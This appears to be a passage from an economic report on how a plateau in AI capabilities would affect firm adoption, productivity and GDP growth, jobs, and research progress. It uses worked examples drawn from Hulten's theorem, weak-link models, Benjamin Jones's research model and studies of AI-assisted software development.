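The J-curve theory can explain almost any disappointing figure, since productivity would be flat whether firms were in the dip or the tool was of little use. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether firms are investing in reorganisation and whether those that do outperform the rest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that firms with broader AI integration, including more investment in their operations, tend to perform better commercially. This is only a correlation, and successful firms may have more money to spend on AI. A long plateau would provide a better test, because firms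 with no new models to absorb would eventually finish most of the reorganisation. If the gains still had not appeared by then, the J-curve would no longer be a good explanation.

### What surveys found in 2026

Surveys of AI adoption disagree widely, partly because having a tool, using it intensively and gaining from it are different things. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey that asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. A chart that joined the two series would show a false jump because the new question covers more uses. Under the old question, about 10% of businesses reported using AI in late 2025, according to the Minneapolis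 Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found much higher adoption than the headline Census figure of 18% for the winter of 2025–26. The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, and weighting firms by employment raises it to 32%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from question wording, the choice of firms and what respondents count as use.

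Two other surveys focus on gains. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) asked companies how they use AI and how it affects their profits. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
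| Having AI | US firms that used it in the past two weeks, May 2026 (Census Bureau) | 19.8% |
| Having AI | Firms in four countries that actively use it (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |
| Using it intensively | AI-using US firms that use it in three or fewer business functions (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | 57% |
| Using it intensively | Executives' average use (Yotzov and colleagues) | 1.5 hours a week |
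| Gaining from it | Executives who report no effect on productivity over three years (Yotzov and colleagues) | About nine in ten |
| Gaining from it | Companies that report any effect on operating profit (McKinsey) | 37% |
| Gaining from it | Workers' own estimate of their productivity gain (The New Republic) | About 5% |

Wider use of AI has not reliably brought larger gains. McKinsey found that the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of companies reporting an effect on profit stayed flat. The American executives whom Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* did see benefits, but measured gains lagged behind perceived gains. Carollo and colleagues reviewed evidence from many sources and judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so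 far.

Executives may not know about some of their staff's AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Managers can't redesign jobs around AI use they don't know about, which may be one reason the benefits stay small.

### A worked example of the adoption curve

The use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the odds of adoption (the share of firms that use the technology divided by the share that do not) grow at a constant percentage rate.

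Data from the Census survey, which appear in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026), show the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. Two points are enough to draw a logistic curve:

1. At 18%, the odds are 18 ÷ 82 = 0.2195. At 22%, they are 22 ÷ 78 = 0.2821.
2. The odds therefore grew by a factor of 0.2821 ÷ 0.2195 = 1.285 in eight months.
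3. At 80%, the odds are 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so they still have to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 0.2821 = 14.2.
4. The number of eight-month periods this takes is ln 14.2 ÷ ln 1.285, or about 10.6. That is 85 months, or roughly seven years, which puts the date in 2033.

This is an illustration, because small errors in the survey can shift the date by years. If the true figure after eight months was 21%, the curve takes more than nine years from then to reach 80%, compared with less than six if it was 23%.

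The example also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. The Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees, so the curve might level off well below 80%. Growth has also been uneven. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share on the older Census question fell by a percentage point in late 2025, to 11%. Above all, the curve counts any use within two weeks, so a country could reach 80% in 2033 with most of its firms still using AI for little more than marketing copy.

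### Whether a stable technology spreads faster

The 2026 surveys measured adoption while models were still improving rapidly, and a plateau could change the pace of adoption. A buyer who expects a much better model next year has good reason to put off a costly installation. AI as Normal Technology notes that new capabilities now reach the public almost at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to adopt them. If models stopped changing, that decision would be easier and staff training would stay useful for longer. A regulator could study one system thoroughly, and an insurer could collect the claims data it needs to price liability cover.

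Some firms are holding back from AI for reasons that a plateau would not remove. Patria.cz's *Víkendář*, which summarises an analysis by Federal Reserve economists, lists the main barriers among firms that did not invest in AI in 2025: outdated company technology, unskilled workers, fear of data misuse and uncertainty about what AI can do. A plateau would directly affect only the last of these. Managers who worry that today's model will soon be obsolete could buy with more confidence, but those who think it makes too many mistakes would be waiting for an improvement that was not coming.

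Developers might also do less to help their customers. OpenAI sends engineers to work with companies such as the tractor maker John Deere to help give farmers personalised advice on applying pesticide. A developer that had lost its investors might have to cut such programmes or charge more for them.

The overall effect of stability is therefore probably modest. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly judge that instant release removed one obstacle to diffusion but probably sped it up only slightly, because the slower steps remained. Stability would probably help most in hospitals and other heavily regulated settings, where AI is already good enough for some tasks but each new version may need to be tested and approved again.

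## How much economic growth a plateau could bring

In the reference case, AI would probably add between 0.5 and just over 1 percentage point to annual economic growth for about fifteen years. The boost would then fade, because AI would no longer be improving and firms can adopt the same technology only once. This estimate comes from a simple calculation about costs, and economists disagree about how well that method suits a technology that affects so many kinds of work.

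### Adding up the savings

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, turns savings on particular tasks into a gain for the whole economy:

productivity gain ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

Productivity means total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Hulten's theorem implies that if deliveries account for 5% of an economy's output and their cost falls by 20%, productivity rises by about 1%. The theorem holds for small savings in an economy with efficient markets, and economists can use it without knowing how industries supply one another.

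Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated that over ten years firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their share of output, and save about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.6% for the whole decade. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) attributes this low figure to the judgements that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks and that most of the measured savings come from tasks that are easy for AI.

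The reference case lasts longer and starts from more capable systems, so larger inputs are reasonable. These are illustrative:

1. AI can help with 40% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their share of output.
2. By 2041, people use it for 60% of those, or 24% of all tasks.
3. It cuts the cost of each by 30%.
4. The productivity gain is 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.072, or 7.2%. Over fifteen years that is about 0.5% a year.

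The 30% saving has some support. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic, draws on field trials and leading firms for starting values equivalent to cost savings of 26% to 36%. The 24% adoption figure is much more speculative. The paper's starting values imply that AI performed about 1.4% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, so that share would have to grow about seventeenfold.

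If the 40% refers to tasks weighted by wages instead of output, the 7.2% productivity gain has to be multiplied by labour's share of income, about 60%, which reduces it to 4.3%. But GDP rises by more than productivity, because firms buy extra equipment to take advantage of the cheaper methods. In the scenarios that Korinek and colleagues model, GDP rises 2.3 to 2.7 times as much as productivity, so a 7.2% productivity gain would make GDP 16% to 19% larger after fifteen years, or a little over 1% a year.

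An earlier Anthropic study gave a higher figure for a situation close to a plateau. According to TIME, it estimated that current models could raise total factor productivity by 1.1% a year if fully adopted within a decade. Much of the difference comes from the savings assumed per task. Anthropic staff had estimated from conversations with its Claude models that the gain per task was equivalent to saving about 80% of the cost. Korinek and colleagues note that their starting values are about a quarter of that gain. Conversations contain little information about how long users later spend checking the answers, so the field trials are probably the better guide.

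The method covers only tasks that the economy already performs. It leaves out new products, such as a new antibiotic, and any speedup in research. It also omits the cost of reorganising firms, which delays the gains and produces the productivity J-curve. Some benefits are not counted in GDP, including the help people get from a free chatbot at home.

### Weak links

Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate when savings are large, because the steps that have not become cheaper start to hold back the rest. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of the Anthropic paper, calls these steps weak links. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

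To see why, suppose 10 of every 100 workers produce digital services and the other 90 produce everything else. People want the two in fixed proportions, and AI affects only digital services.

1. AI makes digital services free, so the 10 workers move to the other industries.
2. Those industries now have 100 workers instead of 90, and their output rises by 100 ÷ 90, or 11%.
3. If AI had instead made digital services only ten times cheaper, the work that used to take 100 people would take 91. Total output would rise by 100 ÷ 91, or 10%.

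Almost all of the gain therefore comes from the first tenfold fall in cost, and making the services free adds only about one more percentage point. The sector's size limits the gain. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti give the example of software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

Weak links therefore limit how much growth falling AI prices could add during a plateau. Once AI is a small part of a task's cost, further price cuts hardly affect the economy unless they lead to AI being used for new kinds of work. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) describes the same limit in terms of physical work. For example, AI might write excellent teaching materials, but a school still needs a teacher and a classroom, so better materials eventually stop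 improving the lessons.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a weak-link model to American history and finds that, on individual tasks, machines' productivity grew at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. A summary of their seminar, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation.

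That finding suggests that a plateau would reduce growth in a way Hulten's theorem doesn't capture. When machines took over a task in the past, the economy gained at once and kept gaining as the machines improved. If AI stopped improving, giving it a task would bring the initial saving and some further savings from cheaper computing, but the quality of the work would improve little.

This model's near-term forecasts are modest. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critique of the weak-link approach, cites results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable only some time after 2100. The 16% to 19% GDP gain from frozen AI is much larger than that 4%, so the illustrative adoption figures above may be too generous. The forecasts also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic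 growth* (2026) reports that in the fastest scenario, which Jones and Tonetti call "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

### Levels and growth rates

Annual growth rates are hard to judge intuitively. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. To become twice as rich in that time, a country must grow 4.7% a year. Annual growth of 16.6% would make it ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

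Korinek and colleagues assume 2% annual growth without AI, which would make the American economy about 35% larger after fifteen years. The reference case would make it 56% to 60% larger. People would notice a gain of that size over time but could easily miss it in any single year.

Moll and Imas regard 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next ten to fifteen years, and growth above 10% as extremely unlikely. They stress that this is not a forecast. They also expect AI capabilities to keep rising explosively, so their baseline describes a world with much better AI than the reference case. For growth to reach double digits, they argue, all of the following would have to hold:

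- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of on goods and services that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and development, so technology itself improves explosively.

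Korinek and colleagues illustrate the range with three scenarios for the United States in 2030, to which they attach no probabilities.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| GDP compared with the path without AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
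| GDP growth over the year to January 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *What will our economic future look like?*, compares the modest scenario to the internet and ranks the substantial one above both the internet and the railroad. It says the extreme scenario would likely require recursively self-improving AI, which a plateau rules out.

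The modest scenario is closest to the reference case in one respect, since in both the gain on each task stays fixed while AI use spreads. By 2041, though, AI does 24% of tasks in the reference case, close to its share in the extreme scenario. Growth is far slower in the reference case than in the extreme scenario because AI takes fifteen years to spread instead of four and the gain on each task is less than half as large.

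Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes no growth rate, so where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. Growth of 3% is plainly below it. Growth of 4–5% would be remarkable for the United States, where the fastest year of the dot-com boom, 1999, reached 4.7%, but fifteen years of it would only double the economy. Over a century, it would multiply the economy about a hundredfold, compared with sevenfold at 2% growth, and a comparison with the industrial revolution would be fair. A plateau is unlikely to sustain such growth, because the boost ends when adoption does. Double-digit growth would be transformative within fifteen years.

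The economy could also change abruptly without a new model. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports research by Imas and co-authors that separates skill at individual tasks from the ability to coordinate work within a firm. Better performance on tasks changes wages and prices gradually and leaves the structure of industries mostly unchanged. Once AI agents coordinate well enough, employment, wages and market concentration could change suddenly. Coordination depends partly on the software that passes work between agents, which developers could keep improving during a plateau. The reference case could therefore begin below this threshold and cross it years later.

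### The case for larger effects

Standard growth theory allows for explosive growth. Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns, because each one needs people to work with it. If machines could also do the people's work, the economy could keep adding machines without labour limiting growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, argues that automating the last tasks matters most, because it removes the last bottlenecks. It describes slow automation as one of the more compelling objections, but concludes that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

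That objection would hold in a plateau, because automation would stop with many tasks left to people and the final bottlenecks would remain. The Bayesian Investor blog forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 on the premise that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes, which would also be false in a plateau.

Some models allow explosive growth even while bottlenecks remain. Bazzichi and colleagues describe one by Davidson and co-authors (2026), in which advances in one field of research feed into others. Growth in this model can become explosive if tasks are automated fast enough. In a plateau, cheaper AI and better products could automate some further tasks, but with a fixed level of capability, automation would eventually slow.

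AI could still speed up research even if its capabilities stopped improving. Korinek and colleagues find only a small effect by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the economy's stock of useful ideas is 0.6% larger than it would otherwise have been. This estimate mostly reflects the larger research budgets that a richer economy can afford, and they consider it a likely lower bound. More than one of the paper's reviewers thought it underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

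By their equations, if frozen AI permanently doubled effective research effort across the economy, the stock of ideas would at first grow twice as fast. The effect would then weaken, because new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. The stock would be roughly 15% larger after fifteen years than it would otherwise have been, and about 27% larger in the end. That would add about 1% a year to output per worker during the plateau, as much as all the savings on existing tasks. Doubling research everywhere is a generous assumption, since Benjamin Jones and co-authors, whose work EconoTimes also reports, expect current AI to double output only in some fields. Still, faster research is the most plausible way for the reference case to exceed the estimates above.

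More independent AI might also bring larger gains from the same tasks. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a world of autonomous agents with one in which AI remains a tool. On average, annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher with agents, but the median difference is 2.6 points, so a minority of simulations with very fast growth raises the average. The simulations assume that developers solve the safety problems of autonomous AI. In the reference case, agents still make mistakes that people have to catch, so it falls somewhere between RAND's two worlds.

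Weak links would matter less if people could easily replace what stays expensive with what becomes cheap. If a video call can replace a business trip, free digital services are worth more than their original share of spending. Korinek and colleagues assume this is fairly difficult, but published estimates vary widely. Unlike fast automation, easy replacement requires no further progress in AI.

### What extra income would do for long-horizon causes

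Growth could help a long-horizon cause even if AI contributed nothing to the work. A richer country collects more tax, and its citizens can afford to give more. But the effect is small at the reference case's growth rates.

If AI gradually makes GDP 17% larger over fifteen years than it would otherwise have been, a public Alzheimer's research programme that always receives the same share of GDP will have a budget about 8.5% larger on average. The extra money adds up to about 1.3 years of funding. It would buy less additional research than that, because scientists' pay tends to rise with incomes elsewhere, and the programme would still have to find patients for its trials and wait for the results.

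Much of the money could be needed for other purposes. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) notes that very fast growth could produce a lot of tax revenue to support workers whom AI harms. Slower growth produces less revenue, and the harm can still be large. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI performs as many tasks as in the substantial scenario but replaces more workers, creates no new tasks for them, and arrives when new capital is hard to obtain. GDP is 7.2% higher in that case, but keeping the incomes of office and professional workers at their previous level would take 84% of the gain.

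Causes that depend on philanthropy could gain more than those that depend on public budgets. In the substantial scenario, income from capital rises by 18.9% and income from labour by only 1.4%, so foundations with large investments would benefit more than a government that relied mainly on taxing wages.

### Jobs and the division of income

Carollo and colleagues found that AI had had only small and mixed effects on the American labour market by mid-2026, with some evidence that it was affecting early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread, so AI probably contributed little to the increase. Jason Furman, an economist also cited by EconoTimes, sees early signs of a small productivity gain but considers the evidence debatable.

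Korinek and colleagues point out that the weak effects so far could mean either that AI will have little effect on the economy or that 2026 is the beginning of a much larger change. Even if AI plateaued, it would not be clear which was true until adoption was nearly complete.

The effects on pay could differ sharply between occupations. In the substantial scenario, wages in office and professional work are 0.3% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 5.9% higher. AI does part of the office work, and demand grows for the physical work that it cannot do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) uses a simple growth model to show that workers keep a lasting share of income as long as some essential physical tasks are not automated. In a plateau, these tasks would probably take longer to automate, unless robots kept improving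 separately.

In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, automating more intellectual work first raises wages, because the economy becomes more productive, and later lowers them, because too many people crowd into the remaining jobs. A plateau could halt automation before wages begin to fall, but this isn't guaranteed.

The slower pace of the reference case should at least make it easier for workers to change jobs. Unemployment rises in the Anthropic model because office and professional workers lose jobs faster than other occupations absorb them, and switching occupations is hard. In past data, only 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who found work took a job outside those occupations, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. Over fifteen years, more of the adjustment could happen as older workers retire and younger ones choose different careers. This would spare many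 experienced workers from retraining, but it could leave fewer openings for new graduates, among whom Carollo and colleagues already see some effect.

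## How to tell whether AI speeds up a cause

Economic growth during a plateau would add only a little to the budgets of most long-horizon causes, so AI would have to help mainly by doing some of the work. How much that helps depends on what the work lacks. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Economists already ask this about labour and capital, since an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, a cleverer assistant would do little for a laboratory that is waiting for its cultures to grow.

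Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed, and experiments often have to be done in sequence. The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power. The laws of physics set absolute limits.

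He has in mind AI far stronger than the reference case allows, smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and running in millions of copies. He expects such AI to eventually find ways around many of the limits, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Frozen AI would do less of this, so a limit that matters in 2026 is more likely to still matter in 2041.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

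Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives Amodei's question a mathematical form. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, who studies weak links in the whole economy.) He treats research as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks in the best possible way. Its goal can be as narrow as finding the structure of one protein or as broad as raising life expectancy. The rate of progress towards the goal is:

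rate of progress = ζ × Z^(φ − 1) × D ÷ [γ × (μ/M)^b + (1 − γ) × (w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

- *Z* is the outcome that the research is meant to improve, and the rate of progress is its growth rate.
- *D* is the research budget.
- ζ (zeta) is a constant that sets how productive research in the field is overall.
- φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. If it is below 1, growth slows as *Z* rises, unless the budget grows.
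- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines, including AI, perform.
- *M* is the machines' average productivity at those tasks, and μ (mu) is the price of a unit of machine input.
- *H* is people's productivity, and *w* is their wage.
- θ (theta) is the strength of the bottlenecks. It is always negative here, and the lower it is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the result. The exponent *b* is only shorthand and lies between 0 and 1.

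A unit of work costs μ/M when a machine does it and w/H when a person does it. The whole expression after the division sign is therefore the cost of a unit of research.

When θ is −1, the result depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks, an average that low values dominate. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1. If the output of one task rises without limit while the other stays at 1, the harmonic mean rises only from 1 towards 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the output of the slowest task, and the benefit of improving only the other task falls to zero.

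To see what AI adds, compare a laboratory that uses it with one where people do everything. The budget and the constants cancel out, which leaves:

gain in progress per dollar = [γ ÷ C^b + (1 − γ)]^(−1/b)

Here *C* is AI's cost advantage, the amount of work a dollar buys from AI divided by the amount it buys from people. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks:

1. If θ is −1, then *b* is 0.5. With AI of unlimited productivity, the first term disappears and the bracket equals 0.5. The gain is 0.5^(−2), or 4.
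2. If AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people, the bracket is 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55. The gain is 0.55^(−2), or about 3.3.
3. If the slowest task sets the pace, *b* is 1. Unlimited AI then gives a gain of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2.
4. With a hundredfold cost advantage, the gain is 1 ÷ 0.505, which is still about 2.0.

The fourfold gain consists of two doublings. First, the laboratory no longer has to pay people for half the tasks, so it can spend twice as much on the rest. Second, the AI's unlimited output on its own half doubles the harmonic mean. When the slowest task sets the pace, only the first doubling remains. If the laboratory can't use the savings to get more human work done, perhaps because there are no more specialists to hire, the first doubling disappears, leaving a twofold gain when θ is −1 and no gain when the slowest task sets the pace.

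The share of tasks that AI can do usually matters more than how good it is at them:

| Share of tasks AI does | θ = −1, AI 100 times as cost-effective | θ = −1, unlimited AI | Slowest task sets the pace, unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 25 | 5 |

This matters during a plateau because falling prices raise AI's cost advantage while the share of tasks it can do changes little. Once AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people at half the tasks, further price cuts can raise the gain from 3.3 to at most 4. Better products and better organisation could still increase the share. But checking the AI's work is a human task, so the share is smaller than a list of AI's abilities would suggest.

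The best evidence on the strength of bottlenecks comes from earlier work by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. They inferred θ from differences between people who worked together, however, and it might be different when machines replace people. Benjamin Jones also suggests checking whether progress exploded after some important task became vastly easier. His computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

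Real laboratories already use machines, so AI starts from a less favourable position than in the all-human example. Benjamin Jones considers a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on equipment, materials and other non-labour inputs. If θ is −1 and everything in that third becomes infinitely productive, progress speeds up 2.25 times. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, the speed-up is 1.44 times. A tenfold speed-up, his threshold for transformative AI, requires AI to take over roughly half of the work that people do now, even if it does its share infinitely well.

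### Progress per dollar and calendar time

A project can become much cheaper without finishing much sooner. Suppose a team testing a new coating for steel bridges spends two years on design, six years leaving painted samples outdoors, and two years on analysis and reporting. The design and analysis cost $8 million and the outdoor test costs $2 million. AI then makes the design and analysis ten times faster and ten times cheaper.

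1. The four years of desk work shrink to 0.4 years. The samples still need six years outdoors, so the project takes 6.4 years instead of 10.
2. The desk work now costs $0.8 million, and the whole project costs $2.8 million instead of $10 million.
3. The team gets 3.6 times as much research per dollar, but the result arrives only 1.6 times as fast.
4. If AI made the desk work instant and free, the team would get five times as much research per dollar and would still wait six years.

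Amodei makes the same point when he writes that a major project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration, however intelligent the AI. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if a fraction *f* of a project's time goes on work that AI makes *S* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S) times faster. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to whole fields. If AI could help with 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, it could make the field at most ten times faster. If it could help with 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, where manufacturers have to build prototypes and convince regulators, the limit would be about 1.4 times faster. These shares are his guesses, and he accepts that they could change as AI opens up new ways of working.

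Lower costs can also bring a result forward indirectly, by letting a team run more attempts at once. Suppose each coating has a one in four chance of working, and the team can spend $1 million a year. Without AI, it tests one coating at a time and needs four attempts on average, which takes 40 years. With AI, four attempts in a row take about 26 years. But the team can now also run two tests side by side on the same annual budget, which cuts the average wait to about 15 years.

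Running attempts in parallel works only if they are independent. If the design of each coating depends on what went wrong with the last one, testing two at once helps much less. Amodei is optimistic about biology partly because he thinks many of its major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. A funder would have to check whether this holds for other causes, since some have only one plausible route to the goal.

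### Informational, physical and political bottlenecks

Jenny Kudymowa, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, asked where AI could relieve bottlenecks in the health systems of poorer countries within two to five years. According to Kudymowa, in *What does AI progress mean for health systems*, it is most useful where the obstacle is a matter of information, coordination or administration, and least useful where the obstacle is physical or political. Her distinction gives three kinds of bottleneck that also apply outside health:

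- **Informational.** People lack knowledge or can't coordinate. A clinic does not know which patients have missed an appointment, or a warehouse learns too late that a district has run out of a drug.
- **Physical.** There are too few trained hands, buildings or supplies, or a process takes a fixed time.
- **Political.** Someone with authority has to provide money, change a rule or make an institution work, and has not done so.

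Kudymowa describes her work as a "shallow review", a quick scan of recent papers and commentary, so its forecasts are tentative. They also cover a much shorter period than a fifteen-year plateau. The categories are more durable, because better software does not increase the supply of nurses or get budgets passed.

An informational bottleneck can result from a physical one. AI can find, sort and summarise existing information, but if nobody has made a measurement, somebody has to make it. AlphaFold predicts in seconds a protein structure that once took a doctoral thesis to work out, but Duraisamy estimates that it learned from experimental data that had taken probably 100,000 doctoral students' years of work to produce. In fields without such data, researchers have to do the experiments first.

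Kudymowa also warns that AI can move a bottleneck instead of removing it. AI tools already screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. In a hypothetical district, staff can read enough X-rays to find 40 patients a week, the laboratory can confirm 60 cases, and the clinics can start treating 50, so 40 people get treatment. The district then buys an AI tool that finds 100 patients a week. Treatment rises by 25%, to 50 people a week. Each week, another ten confirmed patients join a waiting list for treatment, and 40 more wait for a laboratory test. The clinics are now the bottleneck, so a better tool would add nothing. If the clinics expanded, the laboratory would limit treatment to 60.

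For this reason, Kudymowa advises funders to check that later stages can keep up before they pay for an AI tool. She also finds that the main obstacle is often that health systems aren't ready to use existing tools, because of poor local data, weak digital infrastructure or unsettled regulation. Money may relieve these bottlenecks sooner than better AI would.

### What happened in software

Software is the best place to see bottlenecks move, because AI use is further along there than in most other work. A developer writes code and saves it in batches called commits. Colleagues review a set of changes, called a pull request, before it joins the main program. Eventually the developer publishes a new version, called a release.

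Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised the number of commits by 180%, but the gains shrank at each later stage:

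| Output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The figure for releases omits agents that work alone, which cannot publish a release themselves. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that one is hard to substitute for the other. That corresponds to a θ of −3, a tighter bottleneck than Benjamin Jones's −1, though the comparison is loose because the two models divide up the work differently.

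The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, where AI might help most.

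*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year, and they did it in ten months. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

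The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers did not later have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but does not rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

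Volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, can't solve the problem so easily. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence linking AI-written contributions to greater pressure on reviewers and to defensive rules, such as requiring contributors to disclose AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase at their company, so the extra work may depend on who submits the code and how carefully they check it first.

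The two main studies also point to different reasons why the gains grow, which matters if AI plateaus. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of Claude Code, one of the agents, rose sharply when a better model arrived, while gains from autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study period, did not grow. They conclude that better models drove most of the improvement. At the company He and colleagues studied, adoption brought an immediate gain of about 12%, which grew as developers used the tools more, though the researchers could not separate this from the effect of new models. If Demirer and colleagues are right, much of the growth in these gains would stop when AI stopped improving, but if experience matters more, developers would keep improving for some time with the tools they already had.

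### Four questions to ask of any cause

The model and the software evidence suggest four questions.

1. **What is scarce?** Look for the step that sets the date or the size of the final result, and for what that step lacks.
2. **Can AI supply it?** Count only what existing systems can do once people have checked the work.
3. **Can the next step absorb more?** If it can't, ask the first two questions again about that step.
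4. **Do opponents gain the same tool?** If someone is working against the cause, only the difference between the two sides' gains counts.

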